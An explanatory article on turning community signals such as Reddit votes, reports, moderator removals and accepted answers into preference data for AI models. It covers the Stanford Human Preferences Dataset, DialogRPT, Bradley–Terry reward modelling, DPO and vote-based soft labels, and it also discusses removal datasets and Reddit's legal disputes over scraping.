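# Community moderation flags, votes and curated lists as preference data for AI models

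## What are community signals, and what is preference data?

A community signal is a recorded judgment by a site's users or moderators about what other people write there. On online forums, question-and-answer sites and comment sections, readers vote posts up or down and report the ones they think break a rule. Moderators remove some posts, and askers or editors pick out a few as especially good.

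Developers of AI language models are interested in these records because they train their models partly on preference data, which consists of judgments, most often about which of two texts people prefer. Developers usually pay people to make these judgments. Forums already hold huge numbers of them, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and anyone who can copy the threads can try to use them. The subject draws on research into how communities police and reward what their members post (content moderation) and how machines can learn from human comparisons (reward modelling).

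### One comment in one thread

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2023, contains 385,563 pairs of replies to posts on the discussion site Reddit. One pair comes from r/AskCulinary, a section (a "subreddit") where people ask cooking questions. Someone had asked for the best way to take raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that dissolves the connective tissue in citrus fruit, and wondered whether a shorter soak would free raspberry seeds too. The other reply was about using raspberry juice as a dye, which stains brightly but fades to almost nothing within weeks.

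People can judge the enzyme comment only if they see it, and the number who see it is its exposure. The dataset includes a timestamp and a score for every comment, but not the number of people who saw it.

Suppose 12 of those readers vote the comment up and 3 vote it down. Its net score, upvotes minus downvotes, is 9, but the page shows 10 because Reddit starts every comment at 1. A comment with 9 upvotes and no downvotes would also show 10. The two can't be told apart in the dataset, which includes the share of positive votes for the question but not for the replies. By default, the highest-scoring comments appear at the top of the thread, as the primer *What Is Reddit?* explains.

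A voter's intent is harder to determine. In *Why is voting important?*, Stack Overflow advises users of its question-and-answer software to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear, but nobody checks that voters follow this advice. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose 18 subreddits where they expected readers to value replies for their helpfulness, which is only a guess about motives, though a sensible one. We can safely say only that a voter answers some version of "do I want to see more of this?"

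A reader can also report the comment. A report, or flag, is a notice to the moderators, and it means only that a user suspects a post of breaking a rule. The enzyme comment ended with a link, so a reader might flag it as advertising. The flag would then go into the moderation queue, which also collects posts caught by AutoModerator (a tool that matches text against patterns the community has set) and by Reddit's own spam detection. Outsiders who copy the thread can't see the flag.

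A removal is a decision by a moderator or an automated tool to hide a post from other users. Reddit's human moderators are mostly volunteers, who judge whether a post breaks their community's rules. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 of them, who together moderate more than 400 subreddits. Most said they regularly leave the moderation queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions. The text of a removed comment may therefore not contain the reason for its removal, which is a problem for training a model on that text.

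When moderators remove a comment, they hide it but cannot erase it, as the technology site MakeUseOf points out. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) found that removed thread-starting posts often remained visible to anyone with their address, and that moderators' own comment histories listed what they had removed and under which rule. Moderators and their bots removed 4% of all content added to Reddit in 2020, and the company's staff another 2%.

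If the moderators review the flag and approve the comment, it stays in the thread, and an outsider cannot tell it apart from a comment that nobody reported. Some researchers treat a comment's survival as evidence of what the community prefers. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) starts from the idea that communities express preferences through what they accept, engage with and allow to persist. That seems right for a busy thread with attentive moderators, but a comment in a quiet thread may persist because nobody looked at it.

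Last, a curation signal marks a comment as good, and who gives it depends on the site. On Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, the person who asked the question can mark one reply as the accepted answer. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, this means only that the answer worked for the asker. Many askers never come back to accept an answer, and those who do may not change their choice when a better one arrives. Most of Stack Overflow's sister sites nevertheless pin the accepted answer to the top, according to Meta Stack Exchange, so later visitors first see the answer that one person chose. People who choose editors' picks and "best of" lists judge instead whether a post deserves to be an example to others. In all these cases, the public log records the chosen post but not which others the chooser passed over or never read.

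### How a model learns from comparisons

Training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. In the thread above, the raspberry question is the prompt, the enzyme comment is response A and the dye comment is response B. The label is 1 if A won and 0 if B did. Deciding the winner from a log of votes is a separate problem. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and other researchers see comparisons as useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. Telling a better reply from a worse one is much easier than writing either such a formula or a good reply.

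A reward model, also called a preference model, is a model that gives a text a numerical score predicting how much people would prefer it. Developers usually make one from an ordinary language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. To connect the scores to the labels they use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that a judge picks A over B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), where the score r can be any number, turns that fraction into:

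P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that people prefer A is 0.5. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 0.88. If A scores one point lower, it is about 0.27.

In training, the reward model scores both responses, and the formula converts the difference into a probability. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the response people actually preferred. If people preferred A and the model scored A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31. If the model scored A one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger. The reward model learns about human preference only through these corrections, repeated over many thousands of pairs.

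The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same result, 0.73, as scores of 100 and 99, so no point on the scale means "acceptable". Lambert similarly notes that the chosen response in preference data is only the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong.

With individual judges, a probability of 0.73 can be read as meaning that about 73 in 100 of them would pick A. A forum pair has one label for the whole crowd, so 0.73 is instead the chance that A wins the crowd's vote. If enough people vote, that chance can be close to 1 even when individual readers prefer A only slightly.

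In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress that the reward model is a target for optimization, not an accurate picture of human values. Some economists also dispute assumptions behind the method, including that preferences exist and that they can be measured.

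Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces each response's score with the change in its log-probability, multiplied by a constant. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO for its open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. With either DPO or a reward model, the label determines which response the language model learns to favor, and neither method has a built-in way to detect that people upvoted a comment for the wrong reason.

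### Paid annotators

Developers who want human preference data usually buy it. They sign a contract with a data vendor, agree on long written instructions, and receive labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000 and estimates that, as of 2026, a single human judgment costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10. At $1 to $10 each, the 385,563 pairs in the Stanford dataset would have cost between $386,000 and $3.9 million, but Ethayarajh and colleagues got them by copying and filtering public threads. Price is now a weaker argument for forum data because a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. Forum votes still have the advantage over AI feedback that they come from people, often people who care about the subject.

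A developer who pays annotators can also tell them how to judge responses, which nobody does for Reddit's voters. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour. The instructions told them to follow their own opinions and disregard what the company might value. NVIDIA's researchers wanted more uniform ratings for *HelpSteer2* (2024). They wrote detailed guidelines, assigned up to five annotators to each response, kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and discarded the work of annotators who persistently disagreed with the others. The resulting dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, or fewer than 3% as many comparisons as Stanford's dataset.

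Little is also known about who the voters are. A vendor that pays annotators by country and education level at least knows those two things about them, but on Reddit even the moderators cannot see who cast the upvotes. Stanford therefore describes its voters using the demographics of Reddit as a whole, whose users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. That description may fit r/AskCulinary badly. The difference between paid and community data is smaller in published datasets, since some paid ones, including HelpSteer2, are released without annotator identities.

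The most important difference is probably control over what people compare. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and has to choose between them. The responses normally come from the model in training or a closely related one, because developers find that preferences about a model's own output improve it more than preferences about other text. Forum replies come from people, who write differently from AI models, and readers don't have to choose between two replies. The voters who liked the enzyme comment may have also upvoted the dye comment, or stopped reading before they reached it. Someone has to infer a preference between the two afterward by subtracting one vote total from the other.

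Paid labels are also imperfect. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six AI models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Careful instructions and qualified raters do not produce a single right answer where people's preferences differ. There is no reason to expect less disagreement behind a forum's vote total.

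### The question behind the signal

Developers want to know which response an AI should give. They can ask annotators that question, or something close to it, but forum users have not answered it. Voters express approval, people who report posts suspect that a rule was broken, and moderators apply the rules of one community. Their judgments can favor content a developer would reject or count against content a developer would accept. r/RoastMe, a comedic insult forum, had 2.3 million members in 2021, and most developers would not want an assistant to write the kind of comment that does well there. Moderators of r/goldenretrievers have removed unobjectionable photos of dogs because someone had posted them before.

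To train on such signals, a developer has to assume that what people on this forum approved of, for this kind of question, is close enough to what an AI should say. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose their subreddits to make that assumption plausible, but they still caution that the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one and that their data is unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm. The assumption probably holds up better for cooking, where a reader can try the enzyme on a handful of raspberries, than for the dataset's 23,287 pairs from r/legaladvice, where most voters will never find out whether the advice was sound.

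## How is a log of votes turned into training pairs?

A developer who accepts that assumption still has to turn threads of scored comments into preference pairs. This means deciding which threads to copy, which comments to ignore, when a higher score counts as a preference, and how many pairs to take from one thread. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) is a convenient example because its creators published both their rules and their doubts.

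### Choosing threads and comments

Stanford's researchers looked for subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts ask for something and replies rest on more than personal experience, as in r/askscience but not r/AskAmericans. Reddit makes it very hard to list more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts, so they started with those and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each. That gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. The sample leans toward threads that were already popular, and questions with only a couple of replies had little chance of being included.

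The researchers then kept only text posts, not links, that dated from before 2023 and had a score of at least 10. They excluded adult content, and they excluded edited posts, presumably because an edit can change the question after people have voted on the answers. They also discarded comments by moderators, deleted accounts and the person who had asked the question.

Finally, each comment needed a score of at least 2. Scores start at 1, so readers on balance liked both replies in every SHP pair. The pairs compare liked answers with better-liked ones and never include an answer the community rejected, which is one reason a model can't learn to avoid harm from this dataset.

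### Deciding which reply won

Any two remaining replies to the same post can form a pair. The obvious rule gives the win to the reply with the higher score, but early comments tend to collect higher scores simply because more people see them. Stanford's researchers therefore count a win only when the higher-scoring comment was also the later one. If a reply arrived second and still finished ahead, a head start can't explain the result. If it arrived first, a head start might, and they leave the pair out. (One line of their documentation has the rule backward, with the winner written "no later than" the loser, but the explanation around it and the recorded time differences put the winner second.)

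In the raspberry pair from r/AskCulinary, the enzyme reply was posted two seconds after the dye reply and finished with 340 points, compared with 166 for the dye reply. Two seconds of exposure can hardly have affected the scores, yet the rule would have excluded the pair if the enzyme reply had received the same votes but been posted one second before the dye reply.

A side effect of the rule is that, unless comments are tied in time, the first comment in a thread can only lose pairs and the last can only win them. If the first person to reply gives the best answer and the whole subreddit agrees, SHP contains no pair in which that answer wins.

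Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft handled time differently in an earlier and much larger project, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They built DialogRPT, a set of models that predict which Reddit replies will attract the most feedback. Using threads from 2011 and 2012, they paired two replies only if both answered the same post or comment and appeared within an hour of each other. Either the earlier or the later reply could win, but it had to lead by a minimum margin in both points and rank within the thread. The pairs include replies with more downvotes than upvotes, but only as the losing reply.

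The rules yielded 40.7 million pairs based on net score, about a hundred times as many as SHP has. Gao and colleagues built two more sets from the same threads. In one, with 22.3 million pairs, the winner was the reply that drew more direct answers. In the other, with 25.1 million, it was the reply that led to the longer exchange. The rest of the 133 million pairs compared real replies with random or machine-written ones.

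The correlation between a reply's net score and its number of direct answers was only 0.35, so the two measure rather different things. Among possible replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the models predicted little feedback of any kind for "Me too!", the most votes for an offer of a free textbook, and the most direct answers for a request to recommend a review paper. A developer would do better to build training pairs from answer counts for a chatty assistant and from net scores for a useful one.

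On threads from 2013, the model trained on votes picked the higher-voted reply 68.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 53.1% for predicting from the reply's length alone. The researchers also had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. A combination of the three feedback models agreed with the judges on 62.9% of pairs. Adding a model that recognizes human-sounding replies raised agreement to 79.2%. Reddit's users had been voting on comments by other people, which helps explain why their votes contained little information about how machine-written text goes wrong.

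### A thread of four replies

Suppose someone asks how to keep sliced apples from browning, and four replies pass all the filters. Reply A appears at 9:00 and ends up with a score of 40. B appears at 9:30 and reaches 120, C appears at 9:50 and reaches 10, and D appears at 14:00 and reaches 60. The four replies make six possible pairs, and the table applies both rules to them, with an assumed minimum margin of 20 points for DialogRPT.

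| Pair | Time apart | Scores | SHP rule | DialogRPT rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 min | 40 and 120 | Keep, B wins | Keep, B wins |
| A and C | 50 min | 40 and 10 | Drop, A came first | Keep, A wins |
| A and D | 5 h | 40 and 60 | Keep, D wins | Drop, too far apart |
| B and C | 20 min | 120 and 10 | Drop, B came first | Keep, B wins |
| B and D | 4 h 30 min | 120 and 60 | Drop, B came first | Drop, too far apart |
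| C and D | 4 h 10 min | 10 and 60 | Keep, D wins | Drop, too far apart |

Each rule keeps three pairs, but only B over A is in both sets. SHP's rule discards B over C, even though B scored twelve times as high with a head start of only 20 minutes. DialogRPT's rule keeps that pair, but it also keeps A over C, where A's extra 50 minutes in a busy thread could explain part of its lead. Only SHP's rule keeps D over A, which is good evidence because D scored higher despite being posted five hours later.

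Both rules discard the pair of B and D. D was posted four and a half hours after B and reached half its score, and the log doesn't show what D would have reached with an equal start. Both rules also use posting time as a proxy for exposure. If most readers arrived in the afternoon, D's disadvantage was smaller than the time gap suggests.

### Limiting the pairs and splitting the data

A thread with four replies has six possible pairs, and one with 50 replies has 1,225. A few threads attract most of the comments and would dominate the data without a limit. Stanford's researchers took at most 50 comments from each post. They suggest that anyone training on SHP also limit the number of pairs per post, and used no more than five in their own experiment. The same comment can appear in dozens of pairs, so a model can memorize that it usually wins without learning what is good about it. The researchers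 therefore also advise making only about one pass through the data in training.

The developer then sets some pairs aside for testing. The data should be divided by thread, because if B over A were in the training set and B over C in the test set, the model could get the second pair right just by memorizing B. SHP splits each subreddit's posts into 90% for training (348,718 pairs), 5% for validation, which is used to adjust the training (18,436 pairs), and 5% for testing (18,409 pairs). It also shuffles the order within pairs so that the winner comes first about half the time. Otherwise a model could get every pair right by always choosing the reply in the same position.

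The pairs in SHP are not balanced across subreddits. r/AskEngineers, r/AskCulinary, r/AskBaking and r/changemyview together supply more than half of them, while r/AskSocialScience supplies less than 1%. About a quarter of the pairs concern cooking and baking.

A language model of about 3 billion parameters picks the winner in 72% to 73% of the test pairs, and its accuracy ranges from 65% to 80% across subreddits. Stanford's researchers warn that these winners are not necessarily the ones readers would have chosen independently. Reddit shows voters the current score, and a high score attracts further upvotes. A model can therefore predict SHP's labels well without accurately predicting what the same readers would prefer independently.

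The successor dataset, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, applies the procedure to 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, and has well over a million pairs. The researchers loosened the rules for Stack Exchange because they considered its moderation stricter. A question there needs a score of only 5, and may contain edits if its author made them before the answers came in. They set no limit on answers per question, since Stack Exchange questions get fewer answers. They also included answers with negative scores, because they expected a negative score there to mean that an answer is wrong rather than abusive. The Stack Exchange training data therefore includes some answers that a community rejected.

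### How much the size of the gap should count

B beat A by 120 to 40, and D beat A by 60 to 40. In the ordinary format, both pairs carry the same hard label, so training treats the winner as preferred with probability 1. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) illustrates the problem with an SHP thread about cutting the sugar in a cheesecake, where four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. With hard labels, a model learns that the second comment beats the third as decisively as the first beats the fourth. Most people would call the second and third about equal, since both say that the writer uses less sugar.

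The simplest remedy is to drop the narrow wins. SHP lists a score ratio for each pair, the winner's score divided by the loser's, and Stanford's researchers suggest setting a minimum, such as 2. A minimum of 2 removes D over A (a ratio of 1.5) from the apple thread and leaves B over A (3) and D over C (6). The researchers tried this on r/AskCulinary together with the limit of five pairs per post. The model became more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, and they saw no real drawbacks. The WorldPM project has since tested the effect of vote gaps on a much larger set of forum pairs.

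However, a ratio does not reflect how many people voted. A lead of 4 to 2 passes the test, even though a couple of friends could have produced it, while a lead of 300 to 200 fails.

Cho and colleagues keep every pair and soften the label instead. Their method, vote-based preference optimization (VPO), replaces the 1 with a target probability t, calculated from the votes for each response:

t = (vA + c) / (vA + vB + 2c)

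Here vA and vB are the votes for A and B, and c is a constant that the researchers set to 1. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Let θ be the unknown probability that a person prefers A to B. Setting c = 1 assumes that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely before anyone votes. Each vote counts as one person's choice between A and B, and shifts belief toward the values of θ that make that choice more likely. The target t is the average of θ after all the votes. A larger c pulls t closer to 0.5, as if A and B had each started with more votes.

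With a vote of 3 to 2, the target is (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.571. With a vote of 300 to 200, it is 301/502, or about 0.600. In both cases, a hard label would be 1 and the score ratio would be 1.5.

The target changes what the model aims for. If P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to A, the loss becomes

−[t ln P + (1 − t) ln(1 − P)]

which is smallest when P equals t. For 300 against 200, training pushes the scores of A and B apart until they differ by ln(301/201), about 0.40, and then stops. For 3 against 2, the difference is ln(4/3), about 0.29. A hard label has no such stopping point, because the loss keeps shrinking as the scores move further apart. Cho and colleagues observed this runaway growth when they trained a model with ordinary DPO, and found that their targets prevented it.

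VPO gives a 3–2 vote and a 300–200 vote similar targets because it uses only the average of θ and ignores how uncertain θ is. Under the same assumptions, the probability that most people prefer A is about 66% after the first vote and more than 99.999% after the second. A developer could widen the gap between the targets by raising c. With c = 10, they are 0.52 and 0.596, but Cho and colleagues report that c = 1 worked best in their tests.

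The formula also has the same form as the Bradley–Terry fraction pA/(pA + pB), with each reply's votes plus c as its hidden strength p. A model that matched every target exactly would therefore score each reply by log(votes + c). Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had already scored forum answers on a similar logarithmic scale in 2021.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that each vote is a choice between A and B, which isn't true of forum votes. Cho and colleagues use SHP's scores in place of vote counts. Because those are net scores, the formula can't distinguish a popular reply from a divisive one. For D against A it gives 61/102, or about 0.60, which doesn't adjust for the five hours that A had to itself, so a developer still needs a timing rule.

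Experimental support for VPO is mixed. Cho and colleagues trained two fairly small language models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, on SHP with at most five pairs per post. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Win rate on SHP questions / general prompts | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
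|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard labels | 52.9% / 55.9% | 42.1% / 32.7% |
| DPO with a fixed target of 0.7 | 50.6% / 49.6% | 48.4% / 52.1% |
| DPO with VPO's targets | 53.4% / 57.1% | 51.8% / 55.4% |

For Pythia, VPO's advantage over hard labels is smaller than the standard deviation of the results (about 2 points on SHP questions and 1.5 on general prompts). For LLaMA the advantage is large, but training on hard labels had made that model worse, and a fixed target of 0.7, which ignores the votes, recovered most of the loss. Much of LLaMA's gain therefore probably comes simply from softening the labels, and the vote counts contribute a smaller and less certain part.

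### Who may copy the threads

Reddit's terms for using its data have become stricter since SHP came out. Stanford's researchers collected the data through Reddit's API, the interface through which programs fetch posts and scores, with no agreement beyond its standard terms. Under those terms, users kept ownership of their posts, and API users received a revocable license to copy and display them. By July 2023, when Stanford NLP documented SHP-2, the terms prohibited training an AI model on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. The researchers relied on an older version of the terms for the Reddit data. Stack Exchange's content carries a Creative Commons license, which allows reuse with attribution under the same license.

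In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API. In May it cut off Pushshift, an archive that had regularly released copies of the entire site, and in July the API charges began. Reddit later reopened Pushshift only to approved moderators. In 2024 it licensed its content to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and to OpenAI. According to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026), Reddit's licensing terms require partners to delete posts that users remove. Nobody can enforce this requirement on copies of SHP that people have already downloaded.

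Reddit also closed the site to most web crawlers. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes a court filing alleging that since July 1, 2024, Reddit has given Google its own file of crawling instructions and given everyone else one that forbids crawling. Microsoft confirmed that Bing stopped crawling Reddit on that date. The filing also alleges that Reddit cut off the nonprofit Internet Archive in August 2025 after promising it an exemption. Companies with a license can train on this year's votes, which researchers can't get by downloading SHP because its threads date from before 2023.

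Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking the threads anyway. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in state court in San Francisco, alleging that the company's bots had scraped the site to train its chatbot Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copyright. On March 30, 2026, a federal judge disagreed and sent it back, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). She found that Reddit's claims concern broken contract terms, trespass on its servers, users' privacy and misleading statements. The order decides only where the case will be heard, but it matters for the outcome because fair use, the argument that helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defense against copyright claims and not contract claims, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims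 in federal court*.

The second lawsuit, from October 2025, targets the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleges that the three firms got around its barriers by scraping Google's search results, and that they opened almost three billion results pages with Reddit content in two weeks of July 2025. Critics such as Masnick (2026) object, in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, that users own the copyright in their posts and that the firms were scraping Google, not Reddit.

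On July 31, 2026, a federal judge in New York allowed Reddit's main claims to proceed under a law against bypassing technical protections, in this case SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping out automated visitors. The judge dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment against SerpApi, as well as one under a part of the law that covers tools for defeating copy protection. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that SearchGuard controls access to the content but not its later use. SerpApi responded on August 28 with antitrust counterclaims against the Google-only arrangement. Perplexity had to give up its chosen law firm, which had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. As of late 2026, neither court has decided whether the companies broke the law.

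## What do reports and removals record, and can a model learn from them?

The Stanford dataset contains no replies that a community rejected, and removals seem like the natural way to fill that gap. A developer could pair a comment that moderators removed with one they left up in the same thread, and label the removed comment as less preferred. What a model would learn from such pairs depends on why moderators remove comments and how many comments they never look at.

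### From report to decision

When someone posts a comment on Reddit, AutoModerator checks it against the community's patterns. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues note in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018) that some communities set the tool to remove every match, while others have it pass matches to a human moderator. A comment that matches nothing appears in the thread, where readers can report it. A moderator reviewing the queue then removes or approves the reported comment. Moderators can also remove a comment they come across while reading, even if nobody has reported it.

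Removal records mix decisions by people and by programs. In *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, Guo and Caine (2025) studied 340 subreddits that had chosen to publish their moderation logs. From July to October 2019, the logs recorded 14,878 removals, 8,086 by people and 6,792 by bots. So in nearly half the cases, a moderator had written or switched on a pattern beforehand but had not judged the comment or post itself. Half of these subreddits had about two users or fewer online at a time. Bots made a larger share of the removals in the more active ones, so their share may be higher still on big forums. The entries the researchers collected list who acted, when and on what text, but not whether a reader had reported it first.

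On other platforms, too, automated tools and human reviewers check what users flag and may remove the post or ban the account, according to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), and the users who flagged it learn little about what happened next.

### What a flag leaves out

Reasons are no clearer in the log of flags. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, call flags a thin form of communication. On Vine, a short-video service that has since closed, users reported a video with one click and could not give a reason, say how bad the video was, or take the report back. The Guardian, by contrast, made users type an explanation, and YouTube offered nested menus and a field for the moment in the video where the problem occurred.

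A menu of reasons for flagging a post helps only if it includes the user's actual complaint. The photo site Flickr let users object that a picture had the wrong rating ("safe", "moderate" or "restricted"), but not that it should come down. Crawford and Gillespie also point out that no site has a flag for a post that is troubling but worth keeping. And users can pick a category that is plainly false. When a man posted a still from the soap opera *EastEnders* of two men kissing, several Facebook users flagged it as graphic sexual content and Facebook removed it. After a public outcry, the company restored the picture and apologized. A copy of the log made before the apology would show several independent reports, a category and a removal, just as it would for a correct decision.

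Flags also don't all count the same. In 2014 YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers", people and organizations who could flag up to 20 videos at a time, including a counterterrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police. A post may also get many flags because a group agreed to report it. Flags are probably most useful to the platform itself, for deciding what to review first. They are weak training labels, and outsiders can't get them.

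### What moderators remove

Removals at least record decisions, and researchers have collected them. Reddit replaces the text of a removed comment with a placeholder, so Chandrasekharan and colleagues saved public comments as they appeared, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They found 4.6 million removed comments and discarded more than a million that were replies to other removed comments. Moderators often remove replies along with the parent comment, so a reply's own text may not have been the reason for its removal. The final dataset contains 2,831,664 comments from the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals.

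The researchers wanted to know which removals reflected norms that many communities share. The log can't show this directly, because only the moderators of r/nba judge a comment posted in r/nba. So they trained a separate classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) on each subreddit's removed and surviving comments. They ran all 100 classifiers on all the removed comments to predict whether each subreddit would have removed them. Then they grouped subreddits whose classifiers gave similar predictions, and three people read sample comments from each group to name the norms behind the removals.

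The result was 8 norms that hold nearly everywhere, 21 that hold in some groups of subreddits, and 15 specific to single subreddits. The 8 widespread norms come from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers marked for removal. They prohibit personal attacks, racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, pornographic links, and abuse or criticism of moderators. Most developers would want an assistant to avoid all but the last of these.

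The second set is stranger and includes comments that only say thank you, comments that concede a good point, links to Wikipedia in support of an argument, and excessive hedging. Hostility toward Muslims and immigrants appears as a norm violation only in one group of three subreddits, r/videos, r/OldSchoolCool and r/gifs. Removing thank-yous from a busy thread makes sense because they are clutter to everyone except the person thanked, but that reason doesn't apply when one user is talking to one assistant. A model trained on these removals as examples of worse replies could learn to stop thanking people and citing sources.

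However, the three readers inferred these norms from classifiers' predictions about which comments moderators would remove. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means that a classifier catches most of the removed comments and rarely marks a surviving one. The readers could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. Their example of excessive hedging reads like an ordinary reply in an argument, and moderators may well have removed it because of something earlier in the thread. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) later supplied labels for which of the eight widely shared norms each of over 40,000 removed comments broke. Those comments are under 2% of the collection, and the labels don't cover the local norms.

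In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) searched the same removals phrase by phrase for the moderators' criteria. For each subreddit, they trained a model that splits a comment into two parts, scores each part separately, and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because the model is trained to score parts of comments, it can also score a single phrase. A score near 1 means that moderators in that subreddit probably removed comments containing the phrase.

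The scores vary widely between communities. "Trump" gets 1.00 in r/Games, a forum about video games, and 0.58 in r/politics. "Russian" gets 0.96 in r/politics, where users were accusing one another of being Russian spies, and 0.56 on average. In r/fantasyfootball the phrase "should I use" scores high, probably because a rule there forbids threads about a user's own team. Moderators of r/Games often removed criticism of game companies, which is hard to predict from a general rule such as "Be civil".

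The model reached an F1 of 0.80 when it used the two parts of the comment together, close to the 0.81 of a conventional classifier that reads the whole text. F1 fell to 0.69 when Kim and colleagues let the model score only three words at a time. Short phrases therefore contain much, but by no means all, of what distinguishes removed comments.

Removal data can also mislead. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mention a "mod" without criticizing moderators, and 16 of 60 classifiers marked all 50 for removal. In 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" in the dataset had been removed. The researchers take this as support for the idea that many communities may have little tolerance for any discussion of moderators. The percentages make communities look less tolerant than they are, because the researchers built the dataset so that half its comments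 were removed ones, while they put the usual share on Reddit at about 5%. If 90% of the comments containing "mod" in such a dataset were removed, the word is nine times as common in removed comments as in surviving ones. At a 5% removal rate, the odds of removal for a comment with that word are 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. That is about six times the average, but most comments that mention a moderator would still stay up.

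### The same material in different communities

How strictly moderators police a subject also depends on the community. Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, studied comments under Reddit posts that link to news sites, which they classed as reliable or unreliable by their record of accuracy. In r/bicycling, moderators removed 2.01% of the comments under links to reliable sites and 19.35% of those under links to unreliable ones. In r/bitchute, which shares its name with a video site known for conspiracy material, all the comments were under links to unreliable sites, and moderators removed only 0.50% of them.

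In subreddits with links to both reliable and unreliable sources, moderators tended to remove more comments under the unreliable links. Across Reddit as a whole, however, the average removal rate was higher under reliable links (2.82%) than under unreliable ones (2.01%), because many unreliable links appear in communities that remove very little. If a developer pooled all these removals without recording which community each came from, a model trained on them could learn that comments on conspiracy sites' articles are slightly more acceptable than comments on Reuters articles.

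### Why a removal is a poor "rejected" label

Labels are more consistent within a single community, but a training pair still contains only the text of two comments. It usually lacks the reason for the removal, and often lacks the conversation and the user's history, which many moderators consult before deciding. A moderator's own politics may also have influenced the decision.

Guo and Caine found some evidence that moderators follow their written rules. One of them checked 96 removed and 96 surviving posts and comments against Reddit's policy and their subreddits' rules, and agreed with the moderators every time. Two research assistants confirmed the judgments. But the reviewer seems to have known which items moderators had removed, and perfect agreement on 192 cases is more than one would expect even from two moderators of the same forum. The full text of one removed comment was "White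 people problems". Many communities would have left that up, so a model would need the local rules as well as the text to learn why it was removed.

The text of removed comments is often unavailable for training. Guo and Caine explain that the Reddit archive Pushshift never stored comments that AutoModerator removed immediately, and returned only a placeholder for those that people removed later. They could read the removed comments in their own study only because the 340 communities had volunteered their logs. The removals that are easiest to recognize, such as spam and slurs that match a pattern, are also the most likely to be missing from the archive, so counting placeholders underestimates how many bad examples it lacks. Wikipedia is easier to work with because its page histories normally keep the text that editors revert.

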